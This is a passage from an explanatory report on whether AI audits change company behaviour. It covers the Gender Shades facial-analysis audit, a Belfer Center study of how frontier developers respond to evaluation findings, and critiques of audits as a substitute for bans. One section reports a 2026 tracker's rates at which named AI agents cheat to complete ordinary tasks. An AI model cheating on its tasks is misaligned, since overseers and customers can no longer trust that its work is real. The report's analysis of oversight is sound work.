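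### What happened after Gender Shades

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Gender Shades audit. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The test photographs showed members of parliament and were roughly balanced by sex and skin tone. According to MIT Media Lab's summary of the results, *Gender Shades*, all three products did worst on women with darker skin, with error rates of 20.8% to 34.7%. For men with lighter skin, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% and IBM's was 0.3%.

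The auditors sent the companies a version of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017, and the named results became public in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three products and added two more, from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
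|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies from the first audit released new versions of their products. IBM took 66 days from the auditors' notice, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, although IBM's product still misclassified about one in six of them.

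Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once. When one company fixes its product, the others look worse until they do the same. The companies had time to respond because they were notified early, and the approaching publication gave them a reason to do so. Press coverage then brought the results to people who do not read conference papers.

The finding was also unusually easy to act on. Customers could understand a single error rate, and engineers could work on reducing it. More varied training photographs seem to have been a large part of the remedy, and the products became more accurate overall, so the companies gave up nothing by fixing them. A company would have more reason to resist a finding that its most profitable product should be withdrawn.

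The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited evidence for the effect of naming companies, because nobody had run the test on their products in 2017. The 2018 results therefore cannot show how much those products had improved without being named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to IBM's and Megvii's before the audit. This would be expected if being named had led IBM and Megvii to improve, but Amazon may just have had a worse product. Buolamwini had also led the original audit and had an interest in showing that it worked, though she could not easily have biased a repeat of the same test.

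Readers could still have misread the results. IBM ran its own replica of the test and announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the repeat audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%. Both figures were accurate, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have thought the problem was almost solved.

The improvement was also narrow. The companies' systems got better at guessing a person's sex, but not necessarily at identifying people, a task on which NIST later found large racial gaps. To reduce bias, IBM compiled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, without the consent of the people in them.

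Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters to three federal agencies, and Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police forces. These decisions came during mass protests over racial justice, so it is hard to know how much the audit, published two years earlier, contributed to them.

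### A public comparison of frontier models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare named competitors in public. It launched with reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

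Like Gender Shades, the tracker lists simple figures next to companies' names, which METR deliberately avoided doing in its report on four developers. The tracker is closer to an evaluation than to an audit because it reports cheating rates without setting an acceptable level. A business choosing an agent to handle its accounts could still use the figures directly.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. It is too early to know whether the tracker will change what developers do. Gray Swan tests each new release, so later scores will show whether the models improve, though developers may reduce cheating for reasons other than the tracker.

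### How companies responded to findings about frontier models

The broadest evidence on frontier developers is much less encouraging than Gender Shades. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, Belfer Center, 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the researchers searched for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

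The results are easy to misquote because they use different denominators:

- The 1,120 findings include many that called for no response, such as a result showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability.
- The researchers classified 211 as adverse. These were empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks.
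- There were 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance.

Of the 179 significant-risk findings, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

Dividing 154 by 1,120 gives 14%, which understates how often companies neglect adverse findings, because most of the 1,120 findings were not adverse. Using 179 or 211 as the denominator makes less difference. If companies had responded to all of the other 32 adverse findings, 73% of the 211 would still lack a response, and if they had responded to none, 88% would.

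The definition of a response matters more. The researchers counted only specific mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A company could therefore act on a finding and still count as silent. It may fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who prompted it. Its own engineers may have found the problem first, or it may have replaced the model before anyone wrote about a remedy.

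The 86% is therefore the share of findings without a documented response. The share that companies ignored could be much lower, but nobody outside the companies knows what it is. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, for example, 77 would remain, or 43% of the significant-risk findings.

Even when a company has fixed a problem, the lack of a public record is a failure of transparency. A hospital that reads about a weakness in a model it uses wants to know whether the weakness is still there, but for most of these findings, the company has not published that information. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to publish their responses to unfavourable audits.

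A company's announcement of a fix may also need checking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the safeguards in GPT-5.5's final configuration worked. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they did, and OpenAI had no obligation to act on what the institute told it.

The Belfer Center study also compares evaluators of frontier AI with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes could make companies' responses more consistent. Casper had already argued in 2024 for giving auditors deeper access, so the recommendation is unsurprising. It does fit the results, though, since evaluators publish many findings and usually nobody has a duty to answer them.

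### Which audits have had consequences

Auditors outside the frontier companies have sometimes achieved much more. In *AI auditing*, Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. They also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies, and looked for any consequences.

They judged that journalists had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, led companies to change their products and regulators to act. In one case, a settlement with the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements.

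Campaigners and lawyers often got results through the courts. When Idaho used an algorithm to calculate cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against the cuts. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove contributed to the government's decisions to drop an algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams and another that sorted visa applications. Among public bodies, the UK's Information Commissioner can impose penalties, and fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. NIST has influenced policy but cannot enforce its guidelines.

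The effects of academic audits were often unclear, although some were considerable. Researchers withdrew *80 Million Tiny Images*, a widely used dataset, after an audit of its contents. Academics usually aim to publish a paper and seldom pair their findings with demands for a particular change. Only 14% of abstracts for academic audits of products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability.

Consultancies' audits had the least visible effect. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its hiring tools after an audit by ORCAA, but only once a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Birhane and colleagues note that critics found the audit too general to support specific demands.

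These comparisons suggest that an audit is more likely to have consequences when it identifies its target and specifies what should change. It also helps if the auditor works with the people harmed or has legal powers. *AI auditing* finds that it matters less when the audit takes place or whether the auditor comes from inside or outside the company. Insiders may see a product before release but fail to persuade their managers, while outsiders can speak publicly but are easy to ignore.

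The comparison is not fair, however, because Birhane and colleagues gathered academic papers systematically but picked well-known examples from journalism and campaigning. ProPublica's investigations were likely to look more effective than the average conference paper. The consultancies' results may also look poor partly because their work is confidential, and a client might have redesigned a product after an audit without anyone else knowing. The review gives plausible reasons why some audits succeed, but it does not show how often each kind does.

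The examples also help answer Ananny and Crawford's objection about power. Audits led to action when somebody could use the findings in a court, a regulator's office or a market with several competitors. Most of the findings in the Belfer Center study could not be used in any of these settings.

### Do audits displace stronger rules?

Some critics think that even effective audits can be a poor substitute for restricting what companies may do. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the technology industry, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits are taking the place of such restrictions. It contrasts procedural measures, which require a company to document, test or disclose something, with "bright-line" rules, which forbid a practice outright.

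Suppose a company sells software that claims to read job candidates' emotions from their faces. An auditor might find that it scores men and women equally and keeps good records, and the company could keep selling it. A legislature could instead decide that employers should not judge people this way at all. The audit evaluates how well the software works, and people may then forget to ask whether anyone should use it.

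The AI Now Institute is also suspicious of audits because the industry likes them. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and others have promoted their own auditing tools, and a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation would be premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. A large company can treat audits as a cost of doing business. A vague law lets companies and auditors choose what to look for. Deloitte, for example, proposed using its own methods for audits under the Digital Services Act because the law did not specify any.

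Audits also put much of the work on people with fewer resources than the companies they examine. In May 2023 the AI Now Institute's Sarah Myers West called under-resourced third parties "a fairly weak foundation" for policing large technology companies. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, has said she would never agree to audit Facebook because its harms are too diffuse to fit a simple template. Facebook's civil rights audit suggests a narrower audit of such a company can still be useful.

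*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an online essay, has since raised a similar objection about frontier AI. It argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. When experts disagree about whether a technology could cause human extinction, the essay says, caution is the sensible default, but a system of evaluations can let a company proceed until an evaluator proves that its model is dangerous. The burden stays with the company, however, if it needs a favourable audit before it can release a model.

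The main reply to the AI Now Institute is that most rules need some kind of audit to be enforceable. Somebody has to measure a medical system's error rate to enforce a legal cap on it, or examine the training data to enforce a ban on using children's data. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that authorities may find out little when nobody checks properly. A few bans are easier to enforce. If a company advertises banned emotion-reading software, for example, the advertisement is evidence against it. But if the company secretly used the software on its own job applicants, only an inspection would reveal it.

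The AI Now Institute accepts part of this reply. It praises regulators' narrowly focused inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms and the British investigation of Clearview AI. These inspections tested whether a company had broken a clearly stated standard. They are also audits in the broad sense, so the institute's actual objection is to audits that have no such standard or no penalty for failing.

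The remaining dispute is political. Supporters of audits can see them as a first step that makes stricter laws easier to write and enforce, while the AI Now Institute expects audits to take attention away from such laws. Recent American policy has examples of both. The voluntary White House accord is close to what the institute feared, while the draft SAFE AI Act would pair government evaluators with a powerful regulator.

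The objection that published findings may not lead to action applies most strongly to audits that depend on companies' consent, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission to return is poorly placed to recommend a ban. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to set up independent auditing bodies for AI, says that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies. It warns that as people get used to evaluations on the companies' terms, the evaluations may come to serve mainly the developers.
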